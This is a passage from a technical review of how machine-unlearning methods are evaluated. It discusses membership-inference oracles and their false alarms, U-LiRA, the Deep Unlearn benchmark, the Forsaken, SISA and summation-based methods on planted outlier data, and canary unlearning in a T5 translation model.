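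A separate experiment, in which Liu and colleagues used 200 ordinary CIFAR-10 training pictures as the forget set, supports the comparison. Retraining scored 85.32%, which leaves about 24 pictures that still looked like members, again more than 11. The oracle seems more likely to label unfamiliar pictures "non-member", so even perfect unlearning gets a higher forgetting rate on the planted pictures than on ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues conclude from such differences that ordinary data is harder to unlearn, but at least part of the gap comes from the oracle's false alarms.

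The CIFAR-100 oracle shows an even clearer mismatch. It recognised 99.76% of the ordinary training pictures but only 117 of the 200 planted ones, or 58.5%, although the network had trained on both. (Its false-alarm rate is hard to estimate, since assuming equal groups gives about 5% and using the accuracy figure gives about 24%.)

Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already argued that earlier work made the attacks look better than they were by not reporting false alarms. Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting (2021), in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks*, tested for false alarms on unfamiliar data. They trained networks on 12,500 CIFAR-10 pictures and attacked them with three oracles, each based on a single shadow model. On CIFAR-10 pictures the networks had not trained on, the false-alarm rates were between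 45% and 60%. The oracles also classified more than a third of STL-10 pictures as members, although none of the networks had trained on STL-10.

The classifier's overconfidence caused these errors. In a similar experiment with photographs of dogs, the oracles could mistake even a picture of a cat for training data if the dog classifier was confident enough about it. Pictures that the oracles wrongly flagged had an average top confidence of more than 99.7%, while those they correctly rejected averaged about 75%.

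If Liu and colleagues' oracle had flagged a third of the STL-10 pictures as members after retraining, the count would have been 67 instead of 11. With BT and BF unchanged, the forgetting rate for retraining would have been about 60% instead of 93.45%, even though the network would have forgotten exactly as much. A forgetting rate is therefore hard to interpret without the retrained network's score from the same oracle.

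Anything that changes a network's confidence can also change the oracle's results. Hintersdorf and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before they become probabilities. This makes the network less confident but does not change its predicted label or remove anything from its weights. After scaling, an oracle that measures how spread out the probabilities are identified only 47% of the training pictures as training data, down from 84%. Another, which uses the three highest probabilities, still identified 85%. With the first oracle, rescaling alone would produce a forgetting rate of about 44%. The catastrophic forgetting rate should reveal this, because rescaling also affects retained pictures, but it would not reveal a method that lowered confidence only on the planted pictures.

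Liu and colleagues checked their results with a white-box oracle, which also uses information from inside the network. Forsaken's forgetting rate on the STL-10 pictures barely changed, from 97.62% to 97.02%, so the result is less likely to depend on one particular attack. But if the white-box oracle also learned from ordinary data, it could misjudge unusual pictures in the same way.

A matched set of unplanted pictures would help to separate unfamiliarity from membership in the training set. The experimenter could prepare 400 STL-10 pictures in the same way, plant a random 200 and keep the other 200 out of training. Before unlearning, the difference in how many pictures the oracle flagged in each group would show the effect of training on them. After unlearning, the oracle should flag about as many planted pictures as unplanted ones. If it still flagged more planted pictures, unlearning would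 be incomplete, and if it flagged fewer, the method would have gone too far.

Liu and colleagues had pictures available for this control, 1,000 unplanted OOD items for each pairing, but used them to set Forsaken's target confidence vectors. Because Forsaken is designed to make the planted pictures resemble those 1,000, a fair control would need different pictures. For skirts planted in groups of 50, comparing them with held-back skirts would measure only what the network retained about the individual pictures. To detect whether the network had learned a general rule that skirts are birds, the experimenter would have to compare it with a network trained on no skirts.

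### Attacks tailored to each example

Even a matched set only corrects the average. Some STL-10 birds look very much like CIFAR-10 birds and others do not, so a single rule for all of them will keep making mistakes on the same pictures. Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, proposed adjusting for the difficulty of each example. They take a membership score, such as how low the model's error is on the example, and subtract the average score from reference models trained on similar data:

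calibrated score = score from the model under test − average score from reference models

If an ordinary cat photo is easy for every model, the difference is close to zero and the photo no longer looks like a member. On CIFAR-10, this correction raised the attack's AUC from 0.68 to 0.73 when the score was the model's error. AUC is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. But on CIFAR-100, the correction slightly lowered the AUC for the same score, from 0.91 to 0.90.

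LiRA, the attack by Carlini and colleagues, compares full distributions instead of averages. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first work to adapt LiRA to unlearning. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues developed the version that became known as U-LiRA. They distinguish population attacks, which apply one rule to every example, from per-example attacks, which build a separate rule for each. The oracle of Liu and colleagues is a population attack.

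In its basic form, U-LiRA tests an example x with label y as follows:

1. Train many models on datasets that contain the example, then apply the unlearning method to remove it from each.
2. Train as many models without the example.
3. Record the probability p that each model gives to the label y, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1.
4. Fit a normal (bell-shaped) distribution to each group of values.
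5. Compute the same value for the model under test and compare how likely it is under the two distributions.

If the densities of the two distributions at that value are N₁ for the unlearned models and N₀ for those that never trained on the example, then, assuming both cases are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the model trained on it is:

P(trained, then unlearned) = N₁ / (N₁ + N₀)

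If unlearning works perfectly, the two distributions are the same, so this probability is always one half and the attack does no better than guessing. A picture's strangeness affects both groups of models equally, so it no longer produces false alarms by itself.

U-LiRA can also detect unlearning that goes too far. Suppose networks that never trained on a particular skirt give "bird" a probability of about 2%, while networks that trained on it and then unlearned it give 0.1%. An oracle that relies on high confidence might well classify the skirt as a non-member in both cases. On U-LiRA's scale, these probabilities become about −3.9 and −6.9. If each group varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, U-LiRA would correctly identify the unlearned networks about 93% of the time.

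Hayes and colleagues compared U-LiRA with the strongest population attack they had tried. They trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran unlearning on 40 forget sets per network, each with 200 images from one class. Half of the resulting 10,240 unlearned networks per unlearning method served as shadow models and half as targets. Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, but U-LiRA's advantage over random guessing was two to three times the population attack's. The population attack alone would therefore have overstated how much the networks had forgotten.

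The methods ranked in a similar order under both attacks, so an attack that needs little compute may be good enough for choosing between them, even if it underestimates what remains. An average can hide harm to individual pictures, as every method made some forgotten pictures easier to identify than before. One method, which raises the error on the forget set while training further on the retain set, also made nearly 70% of the retained pictures in the class easier to identify.

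Hayes and colleagues also applied U-LiRA to planted text. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 language model with and without 300 planted examples of random characters, invented private facts and false answers. After unlearning by further training on the retained text, U-LiRA remained at least 80% accurate on everything except the random characters. Its accuracy on those was lowest after two passes through the data, but by the tenth pass it had returned to its level before unlearning. Hayes and colleagues attribute this recovery to excessive unlearning, which made the strings identifiable by their unusually high error.

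The main drawback of U-LiRA is the amount of computation it needs. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) notes that the basic procedure is usually infeasible because it repeats training and unlearning for every example. Researchers therefore reuse models, since each one can supply data for every example in its forget set. Planted data could reduce the computation further, because the same networks trained on clean data can provide the "never trained" distribution for every planted picture.

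The shadow models must also match the method under test. According to *WARP* (2025), U-LiRA is adapted to that method because it applies the same unlearning algorithm, with the same settings, to every shadow model. Even so, Hayes and colleagues found a case in which the values after unlearning did not follow a bell curve, so the fitted distribution was poor and the attack could miss a real difference.

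U-LiRA has nevertheless become a common standard. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* calls it the strongest per-example benchmark for unlearning to date, and uses 128 shadow models and 128 targets on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) lists another per-example attack, RULI, which measures both how well unlearning worked and how much privacy risk remains.

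### A benchmark of 18 methods

In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) compared 18 unlearning methods on nine combinations of five image datasets and two kinds of network. They repeated each test from ten random starting points. For each method, they searched through 300 settings for the ones that suited it best, and the method then had to forget a random 10% of the training images.

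They first used a population attack that tries to tell forgotten pictures from test pictures, and converted its accuracy into a score called indiscernibility:

indiscernibility = 1 − |2 × attack accuracy − 1|

The score is 1 when the attack is only as accurate as guessing and 0 when it is always right. Unlike the forgetting rate, the score is also low when the attack is wrong much more often than chance, because that would also reveal a difference between the two groups.

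Two methods, Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose, were in the top group for indiscernibility in all nine combinations. The first compares how the forget and retain sets would change the network's weights, resets the weights with the smallest combined signal and trains further on the retain set. The second swaps the rows and columns of the network's image filters and then trains on the retain set, without using the forget set. Just training further on the retain set also did well, while raising the error on the forget set alone did badly. Fisher Forgetting did not produce a full set of usable models in any combination.

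Cadet and colleagues then applied U-LiRA to the best-performing methods, using 640 unlearned CIFAR-10 networks for each. They conclude that Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose resist the attack. These two methods did better than those Hayes and colleagues tested, but the result covers only one dataset and one kind of network. The forget sets were also random, which makes the test weak. Cadet and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to particularly challenging data.

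A network can resist an attack and still differ from the retrained one in other ways. On CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-18 network, the population attack did no better than chance against Masked Small Gradients, but test accuracy was only 38%, compared with 53% for Convolution Transpose and 55% after retraining.

The benchmark also shows why population attacks mislead about individual pictures. On CIFAR-100, the attack was right about half the time against the retrained ResNet-18 networks, which is the expected rate. Yet it flagged 10% of the forget set as members in all ten retrained networks, compared with about 0.1% if its answers were independent coin flips. The attack therefore repeatedly misclassifies the same pictures, since none of the retrained networks trained on them. Cadet and colleagues also found pictures that the attack flagged in all ten networks for 13 of the 18 methods, and describe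 them as difficult to forget. Some may be, but others may be false alarms of this kind. U-LiRA can distinguish these cases because it compares each picture with models that never trained on it.

Recent results still depend on which attack researchers use. In *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), U-LiRA scored 50.6 against a new method for removing a whole class, where 50 is chance, while a population attack scored 68.6 in the same setting. This reverses the pattern Hayes and colleagues found. The population attack may be responding to differences between the forgotten class and the rest of the data, and those differences would remain even after retraining. When the task was removing individual CIFAR-10 pictures, U-LiRA could not distinguish any method's results from those of the original model. Either the methods did little, or the original model had memorised too little about those pictures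 for the test to show a difference.

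## What unlearning methods achieved on planted data

Liu and colleagues planted their data to test Forsaken, a method that adjusts the weights of a trained network instead of training a new one. The later version of *Learn to Forget* compares Forsaken with full retraining and three other methods. Few later papers adopted Liu and colleagues' recipes, so these early results are still most of the evidence on how unlearning methods handle this kind of planted data.

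### How Forsaken works

Forsaken looks for changes to the weights that make the network respond to planted items as it responds to items it has never seen. It works as follows:

1. Run the trained network on OOD items that it did not train on (1,000 for each pairing). Group the resulting confidence vectors by predicted label and average each group. These averages are the target.
2. Run the network on the forget set.
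3. Measure how far these outputs are from the target, and add a penalty for changing the weights.
4. Use an optimiser to find weight changes that reduce this total. Liu and colleagues call the set of changes a mask gradient.
5. Apply a multiple of the changes to the network and return to step 2.

The optimiser minimises:

KL(outputs on the forget set, target) + λ × Σ ω_d |μ_d|

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of probabilities p and q is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ). It is zero when they are equal and grows the more they differ. If a network assigns a 99% probability to a planted review being favourable, and the target is 60%, the divergence is about 0.46. If Forsaken lowers that probability to 70%, the divergence falls to about 0.02.

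The other term discourages damage to the rest of the network. μ_d is the change to weight number d, and ω_d measures how sensitive the network's error on ordinary data is to that weight. Forsaken estimates this sensitivity from a sample of less than 1% of the training set. The term therefore penalizes changes more heavily for weights that matter more for ordinary pictures. The constant λ sets the penalty's overall strength. Because the term adds up absolute changes, it is an L1 penalty. Liu and colleagues chose this type because they considered it smoother than the alternatives, but L1 penalties are better known for keeping many values at exactly zero, which also suits a method that should alter few weights.

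Forsaken usually did best after a few tens of rounds. Further rounds hardly raised the forgetting rate but kept lowering accuracy, so the user has to know when to stop. Forsaken did slightly worse on networks that had trained for less time and memorised less.

Liu and colleagues also describe a use in federated learning, where users train a shared network on their own devices and send only weight updates to a server. A user could compute a mask gradient locally and send it in place of a normal update.

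### Why the target is not uniform

Liu and colleagues define the ideal output for OOD data outside the training set as complete uncertainty, which for CIFAR-10 means a probability of 10% for each of the ten labels. They did not use this as the target for a forgotten picture because real networks rarely behave that way. Even for random, meaningless inputs, a network gives some labels higher probabilities than others.

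A forgotten skirt with ten equal probabilities would therefore stand out from skirts the network had never seen, so an attacker could recognise it. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) describes the same danger in language models. If unlearning pushes a model's predictions away from those it makes on inputs it was never trained on, membership inference becomes easier and the model becomes less useful.

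Liu and colleagues' target has its own weakness, because it comes from the original network, which was trained on the planted items. If this network has learned from fifty planted skirts that skirts are birds, its confident "bird" labels for unplanted skirts become part of the target, and Forsaken may preserve some of the rule it should remove. Few of the 1,000 unplanted pictures from Tiny ImageNet would be skirts, because the dataset has 200 classes. But News has only five held-out groups, so many of its unplanted texts would come from the same groups as the planted ones.

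### The methods in the comparison

The three methods besides full retraining come from earlier work, and Liu and colleagues had to adapt two of them to neural networks.

*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, by Cao and Yang, introduced summation-based unlearning, which rewrites learning algorithms so that the model depends on the data only through a few sums. A simple spam filter, for example, needs only counts of how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail. To forget a message, it subtracts that message's words from the counts and recomputes its probabilities, which gives the same result as retraining without that message. For one malware detector, unlearning took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day.

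Neural networks do not fit this scheme. The update from each picture depends on the current weights, which depend on all earlier updates. Training on a planted skirt in the first pass slightly changes every later update, and subtracting the skirt's own updates does not undo those changes. Liu and colleagues nevertheless recorded the updates from the planted items during training and subtracted them during one extra pass. Cao and Yang had proposed the method for simpler models, such as naive Bayes classifiers, so it was a weak baseline here.

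*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA, which splits the training set into separate shards and trains one network on each. The networks vote on every prediction. Within each shard, SISA adds the data one slice at a time and saves the weights before each new slice. To delete a picture, it retrains only the network whose shard contained the picture, starting from the weights saved before that picture's slice was added. No trace of the picture remains, because no part of the final system has trained on it.

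SISA saves time only when deletions are few. If a company deletes K items at once from N training items in S shards, the expected number of items it has to train on again is:

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

With ten shards, deleting one item means retraining on about 10% of the data. Liu and colleagues used ten shards of 100 slices each and deleted 200 items. The chance that even one shard contained none of those items, and so needed no retraining, was less than one in a hundred million. Each shard would hold about 20 of them, with the earliest usually in one of the first few slices, so the weights saved after each slice were of little use. Bourtoule and colleagues had found that sharding stops helping when deletions exceed about 0.075% of the dataset, and the 200 planted pictures were probably about 0.8% of the CIFAR-10 network's training data.

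The test therefore put SISA at a disadvantage it would not have when deleting a single hospital letter. *IDSISA* (2026) reports that one deletion from CIFAR-10 took 147 minutes with SISA and eight to ten hours with full retraining. SISA loses most of this speed advantage when deletions affect every shard, as *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) also found.

Liu and colleagues' SISA-DP method draws on *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020). The algorithm in that paper also trains separate models on parts of the data, but it averages their weights and adds random noise before publishing the model. After a deletion, it continues training from the existing weights instead of starting again. The noise hides the small remaining difference from a retrained model.

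The proof covers only convex models, where training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Neural networks are not convex, so the guarantee does not apply to the networks in this test. Liu and colleagues implemented SISA-DP much like SISA, but with extra steps to preserve accuracy and with noise set to a differential privacy level of ε = 16. Since e^16 is about 8.9 million, the guarantee at that level is very weak even where the theory holds.

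### Forgetting rates

The table gives each method's forgetting rate, followed in brackets by the number of planted items that would still look like members afterwards, out of 200:

| Pairing | Retraining | Forsaken | Summation-based | SISA | SISA-DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and STL-10 | 93.45% (11) | 97.62% (4) | 86.91% (22) | 91.67% (14) | 94.05% (10) |
| CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | 94.89% (9) | 98.29% (3) | 93.75% (11) | 96.03% (7) | 97.16% (5) |
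| CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet | 96.58% (4) | 95.73% (5) | 71.79% (33) | 86.32% (16) | 89.74% (12) |
| IMDB and customer reviews | 94.36% (11) | 98.46% (3) | 43.59% (110) | 95.89% (8) | 96.41% (7) |
| Reuters (35-11) | 94.79% (10) | 96.35% (7) | 81.25% (36) | 95.32% (9) | 93.75% (12) |
| News (15-5) | 95.06% (8) | 97.53% (4) | 86.93% (21) | 92.26% (13) | 94.44% (9) |

Forsaken scored between 95.7% and 98.5%, and retraining between 93.5% and 96.6%. Forsaken also worked on logistic regression and support vector machines, two simpler kinds of model, where it scored between 90.9% and 98.8% on the text pairings. Varying the number of planted items from 100 to 300 made only a modest difference.

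Summation-based unlearning clearly failed on the film reviews, where more than half of the planted items still looked like members. It scored a fairly high 86.91% on the STL-10 pictures, but its catastrophic forgetting rate there was 79.92%, compared with 13.42% for Forsaken. On CIFAR-100, it damaged the whole network, affecting ordinary pictures (72.33%) about as much as planted ones (71.79%). The test exposed this failure only because Liu and colleagues measured the effect on both groups.

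Forsaken's catastrophic forgetting rates ranged from 2.92% to 19.92%. SISA had a slightly lower rate on the film reviews, 2.19%, although Liu and colleagues write that Forsaken had the lowest rate in every experiment.

The differences between the better methods are much harder to interpret. Retraining and SISA both remove the planted items completely, so incomplete forgetting cannot explain the 12-item gap between their scores on CIFAR-100. Forsaken's score never differed from retraining's by more than eight items, and a gap smaller than 12 is weak evidence about how much a network has forgotten.

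SISA's scores probably differ because it averages the outputs of several networks, each trained on a tenth of the data, whereas the oracle learned from a single network. Liu and colleagues used the same oracle for all methods to make the comparison fair. They also give only one count of members before unlearning for each pairing, although a SISA ensemble may have memorised fewer items at the start. The bracketed numbers are based on the assumption that all methods started from the same count.

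Forsaken's results are no closer to those of retraining than SISA's or SISA-DP's are. Summed over the six pairings, its counts differ from those of retraining by 29 items, compared with 26 for SISA and 20 for SISA-DP. These totals are also too close to support a ranking.

### Accuracy and running time

The methods differed more in what they did to accuracy. With STL-10, Forsaken cost 3.34 points of test accuracy. SISA's loss depended on the number of shards:

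| Shards | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost by SISA, in points | 0.0 | 1.07 | 3.56 | 7.47 | 11.56 | 14.78 |

With ten shards, each SISA network trained on only about 2,500 pictures. The 200 deletions required retraining every shard anyway, so the split saved almost no time. With two shards, SISA lost less accuracy than Forsaken.

Sharding sometimes lowers accuracy less than this. On Covertype, a large table of forest measurements, *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) reports that going from 5 to 200 shards lowered SISA's accuracy only from 71.99% to 70.60%. Bourtoule and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and using ten shards lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about four points.

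The exact accuracy figures in *Learn to Forget* may be unreliable. Its tables give the same loss of 3.34 points for three different pairings, and the loss for the film reviews is 3.34 points in one table but 2.66 in another. SISA with a single shard is equivalent to full retraining and shows no change in accuracy, even though the clean CIFAR-10 network was 5.26 points more accurate than the one with planted STL-10 pictures.

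In the larger experiment, with 90 Tiny ImageNet classes as the task, retraining raised test accuracy by 2.06 points. Forsaken lowered it by 3.12 points, SISA by 12.25 and summation-based unlearning by 47.05. Forsaken's network was therefore more than five points less accurate than the retrained one.

Forsaken's clearest advantage was speed. On the STL-10 pairing it took 15 seconds, compared with 46 for summation-based unlearning and 1,088 for retraining. Across the six pairings, it was about 68 to 158 times faster than retraining. Its running time depends mainly on the size of the forget set, rising from 4 seconds for 50 Tiny ImageNet images to 25 seconds for 300. A larger training set makes little difference. In the 90-class experiment, retraining took 2,011 seconds and Forsaken took 16.

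SISA took about 1,001 seconds on the STL-10 pairing. In all six pairings, its reported time is 92% of the retraining time to within about a hundredth of a second. Separately measured times would rarely have such a constant ratio, so Liu and colleagues may have calculated the SISA times from the retraining times.

### Trading forgetting against accuracy

Liu and colleagues varied the penalty to find out how much accuracy Forsaken has to give up. They also compared the weighted penalty with a plain one that treats all weights alike. Each cell gives the forgetting rate and the points of test accuracy lost:

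| Penalty | CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | IMDB and customer reviews | Reuters (35-11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 97.72%, 8.54 | 98.46%, 6.21 | 97.39%, 7.85 |
| Plain, λ = 0.1 | 97.72%, 4.96 | 94.43%, 4.14 | 93.39%, 5.59 |
| Plain, λ = 1 | 87.75%, 3.50 | 88.72%, 2.32 | 85.54%, 2.64 |
| Weighted, λ = 10 | 98.29%, 3.34 | 98.46%, 2.66 | 96.35%, 4.61 |
| Weighted, λ = 100 | 78.97%, 1.13 | 89.74%, 0.67 | 86.98%, 1.19 |

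Weighting the penalty helps. On CIFAR-10, the weighted penalty reached a forgetting rate of 98%, compared with 88% for the plain one, when each lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points. On the two text pairings, the strongest weighted penalty produced slightly more forgetting than the plain penalty with λ = 1 and lowered accuracy by less than half as much.

Neither weighted setting of Forsaken matched retraining on CIFAR-10. Retraining left nine Tiny ImageNet pictures that looked like members, while Forsaken left three with λ = 10 and 37 with λ = 100. A value in between might come closer, but finding it would require comparing against a retrained network, and unlearning is supposed to avoid retraining.

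Liu and colleagues recommend a high penalty unless there is a strict requirement on the forgetting rate. They argue from an experiment with text that even a rate of 80% is enough to prevent data leaks through unintended memorisation. They trained a two-layer LSTM on the Penn Treebank with 100 canaries, as in *The Secret Sharer*, and used Forsaken to remove the canaries. The canaries' average exposure fell as the forgetting rate rose. Liu and colleagues treat an exposure below 10 as safe because an attacker then has a negligible chance of extracting the text.

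For a canary with about 2^30 possible values, an exposure of 10 means that roughly a million strings (2^20) rank at least as high. Guessing the canary would therefore be slow, but the network may still retain some trace of it, because only about one in a thousand strings that the network never saw has an exposure as high as 10. An average over 100 canaries could also hide a few that are still easy to extract. The experiment is therefore better evidence that unlearning protects against extraction than that it brings the network close to a retrained one. It is also unclear whether a forgetting rate that is safe for text would be safe for pictures.

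### Unlearning from the forget set alone

Forsaken is fast partly because it uses almost none of the data that the network should retain. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) studied the stricter case in which an unlearning method receives only the trained model and the forget set. They proved that for some learning algorithms, no such method can always come close to retraining.

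Different training sets can produce the same model. For example, a learner might receive numbers labelled positive or negative and return the smallest number labelled positive as its threshold. If one training set has positive examples at 3, 4 and 9, and another has them at 3, 8 and 9, both give a threshold of 3. If a user then withdraws the 3, retraining gives 4 for the first set and 8 for the second. An unlearning method given only the threshold and the number to delete receives the same input in both cases, so it cannot reliably return the right threshold for each.

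The same reasoning gives a lower bound on ε. Suppose k training sets produce the same model, but retraining without the forget set produces widely separated models. These retrained models are the unlearning method's targets. Its output distribution is the same in all k cases, so at least one target gets a probability of 1/k or less. Retraining would hit that target almost every time, so the ratio between the two probabilities is at least about k, and ε must be at least about ln k. With a thousand such training sets, this is about 7. Radić and colleagues use a related measure, Rényi divergence, which gives the same bound when retraining and the method's added noise rarely miss their targets.

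The distance between the targets also matters. A hard-margin support vector machine separates two classes with the widest possible gap, and deleting one example can move its solution arbitrarily far. Therefore, if a forget-only method adds a fixed amount of Gaussian noise to its results, no finite ε holds for every dataset.

If a model stored its entire training set, the method could recover the retain set from it and avoid the problem. Radić and colleagues therefore calculated how much a model has to memorise for forget-only unlearning to succeed. Suppose the threshold learner's n examples come from N possible positions. On a suitable distribution of training sets, its ordinary output carries log₂(N/n) bits about the data. To unlearn up to m examples accurately, where m is at most half of n, the model must carry roughly m times as much. If N/n is 1,024 and m is 200, it needs about 2,000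 bits instead of 10.

These worst-case results do not show that Forsaken must fail on a given network. Neural networks already memorise a lot, and whether an unlearning method could use this information is an open question. According to Radić and colleagues, forget-only methods typically succeed because the deletion is easy, the model is stable, a substitute replaces the missing data, or the definition of unlearning is weaker than closeness to retraining. The last two reasons apply to Forsaken, because its 1,000 unplanted items substitute for information about the retrained model and the forgetting rate is a weaker test than closeness to retraining.

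A planted skirt is also fairly easy to delete, since the rest of CIFAR-10 contains little information about skirts and a general estimate of how networks classify unfamiliar pictures may be good enough. The cat labelled "chair" could be harder. A retrained network would probably answer "cat", unless the retain set contains a second copy with the same wrong label, in which case it would probably still answer "chair". The original network may be equally confident about "chair" with or without the second copy, so a method that uses only its outputs on the forget set could not determine which answer is right.

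Other recent methods replace the missing data more explicitly. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) points out that earlier methods using only the weights and the forget set could remove whole classes but not particular examples from different classes. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) replaces the original dataset with a surrogate and adds noise to the model to obtain a provable guarantee. The noise needed depends on the statistical distance between the two data distributions, so a poor surrogate requires more, which tends to make the model less accurate.

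## Whether results on planted outliers carry over to ordinary data

Liu and colleagues also tested Forsaken on ordinary data. They drew 200 examples at random from each training set, planted nothing, and took the target from the network's outputs on 1,000 test examples. The forgetting rates were lower than for planted data:

| Dataset | Retraining, planted | Retraining, ordinary | Forsaken, planted | Forsaken, ordinary |
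|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (STL-10 planted) | 93.45% | 85.32% | 97.62% | 88.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.58% | 94.24% | 95.73% | 87.96% |
| IMDB | 94.36% | 84.77% | 98.46% | 94.04% |
| Reuters | 94.79% | 83.13% | 96.35% | 86.25% |
| News | 95.06% | 85.47% | 97.53% | 90.12% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary data is harder to unlearn because it is so closely related to the task. But retraining also scored lower on ordinary data, even though a retrained network has nothing to unlearn. It scored lower because it confidently recognises many ordinary examples it never trained on.

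A lower forgetting rate can therefore mean either that a method left more of the data's influence in the network or that the examples look like members whether or not the network trained on them. Subtracting retraining's rate from Forsaken's roughly separates the two. On CIFAR-10, Forsaken scored 4.2 points above retraining on the planted pictures and 3.3 points above it on the ordinary ones. Forsaken's rate fell nine points between the two sets, and retraining's fell almost as much. On the three text datasets, Forsaken's lead over retraining was larger on ordinary data than on planted data, growing from 4.1 to 9.3 points on IMDB, for example. If the larger lead is a fault, it means Forsaken made the network too unsure about ordinary reviews.

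CIFAR-100 is the only one of the five datasets that supports the claim that ordinary data is harder to unlearn. Retraining's rate fell by only 2.3 points there, while Forsaken's fell by 7.8. After Forsaken, 23 of the 200 ordinary pictures still looked like members, compared with 11 after retraining, so the evidence is a difference of 12 pictures. The CIFAR-100 network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly but only about half of the test pictures, so it has probably memorised many ordinary pictures, which leaves Forsaken more to remove.

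Forsaken also lowered test accuracy more when it unlearned ordinary data than when it unlearned planted outliers, but here too the reference network's accuracy differs between the two cases. With Tiny ImageNet pictures planted in CIFAR-10, Forsaken lost 3.34 points, which left it 4.4 points below the clean network. Removing 200 of about 25,000 ordinary pictures should hardly change a retrained network's accuracy, so Forsaken would have to lose more than 4.4 points on ordinary pictures to fall further below the retrained network than it did with planted ones.

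### Random strings and ordinary sentences in a translation model

Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) compared unlearning of in-distribution and out-of-distribution data in a language model in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*. They trained T5-base, a model with 220 million parameters, on WMT14 English–German, a translation dataset of about 4.6 million sentence pairs. After 45,000 training steps, the model had a BLEU score of about 26. BLEU measures how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a human translation. At this score, the gist is clear but the grammar has errors.

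They added canaries and ordinary sentence pairs to the training set. Each canary was a string of ten random letters and digits. The ordinary pairs came from the dataset's validation split, which the model would not otherwise have trained on. There were three sets of 512 canaries and three sets of 512 ordinary pairs. For each kind, the model saw one set once, another ten times and another 100 times.

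This comparison is better controlled than the one with Forsaken, because the canaries and the ordinary pairs were both added to a standard training set with the same repetition counts. But the ordinary pairs were longer, which might itself affect how fast a model unlearns them.

Baluta and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn a set. Each step changes the weights to raise the model's error on the forget set. They processed 32 examples per step, so one pass through a set took 16 steps. They trained their reference model without any of the added examples.

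Their measure, generalised exposure, extends exposure from canaries to ordinary sentences. Let L(x) be a model's loss on a text x, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. The measure compares this loss with the losses on n texts r that the model never saw:

g(x) = (1/n) × Σ L(x) / (L(x) + L(r))

generalised exposure = log₂(average g(x) for retrained models) − log₂(average g(x) for unlearned models)

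The comparison texts were 10,000 other random strings for canaries and 3,003 pairs from the test split for ordinary pairs. Suppose a model has a loss of 15 on every unseen random string. A retrained model also has a loss of 15 on the canary, so g is 15/30, or one half. If the unlearned model still has a loss of only 5 on the canary, g is 5/20, or one quarter, and the generalised exposure is −1 − (−2) = 1. A value of 0 means the unlearned model matches the retrained one on this measure, and a negative value means unlearning has gone too far.

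Ordinary sentences need the comparison with a retrained model because even a model that never saw them can translate some of them easily. With natural logarithms, the absolute value of generalised exposure is a lower bound on ε in the formal definition of unlearning. The averages used in this bound should cover many training runs, but Baluta and colleagues trained one model of each kind for their main comparison, so their figures only approximate the bound.

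One pass of gradient ascent on the canaries barely lowered the BLEU score, but it left their average exposure above 1. On the ordinary pairs, exposure fell to its minimum within a pass, and the BLEU score fell with it. The number of repetitions did not change this pattern. Baluta and colleagues also trained another model in which different sentences were repeated 100 times, and the pattern was the same.

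The size of the trace the canaries left is less certain. Baluta and colleagues interpret an exposure of 1 to mean that the canaries were still half as surprising to the model as unseen strings. But the upper limit they give for the canaries' exposure applies to the older, rank-based measure, on which an unseen string scores about 1. If the results use that measure, the canaries may have been closer to forgotten than this interpretation suggests.

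Gradient ascent caused the loss of translation quality, since the reference model never trained on the ordinary pairs and translates about as well as the original. It also failed to unlearn the pairs accurately. For pairs seen 100 times, the first step that brought average exposure below 0.5 lowered it to −0.51. By the end of the pass, the spread of the model's losses on the forgotten pairs was very different from the reference model's. Stopping earlier brought the two spreads closer together.

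To explain the damage, Baluta and colleagues took each sentence pair in the forget set and found the ten most similar pairs outside it, among those the model had been trained on ten times. They judged similarity by a model's internal representations. The exposure of these similar pairs also fell, and it began falling before the BLEU score did. The exposure of similar pairs from the test split changed by at most about 0.1, but the model had not memorised those pairs, so their exposure had little room to fall.

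The neighbours of the pairs seen 100 times made up 421 of the 512 candidates, so the selection left out few candidates. The experiment is therefore good evidence that unlearning some memorised sentences damages others, but weaker evidence that similarity is the reason. Gradient ascent on one set of canaries had less effect on other canaries.

Canaries and ordinary sentences probably differ only in degree. When Baluta and colleagues divided the ordinary pairs by how difficult they were for the reference model, unlearning the harder pairs with gradient ascent did slightly less damage for the same amount of forgetting.

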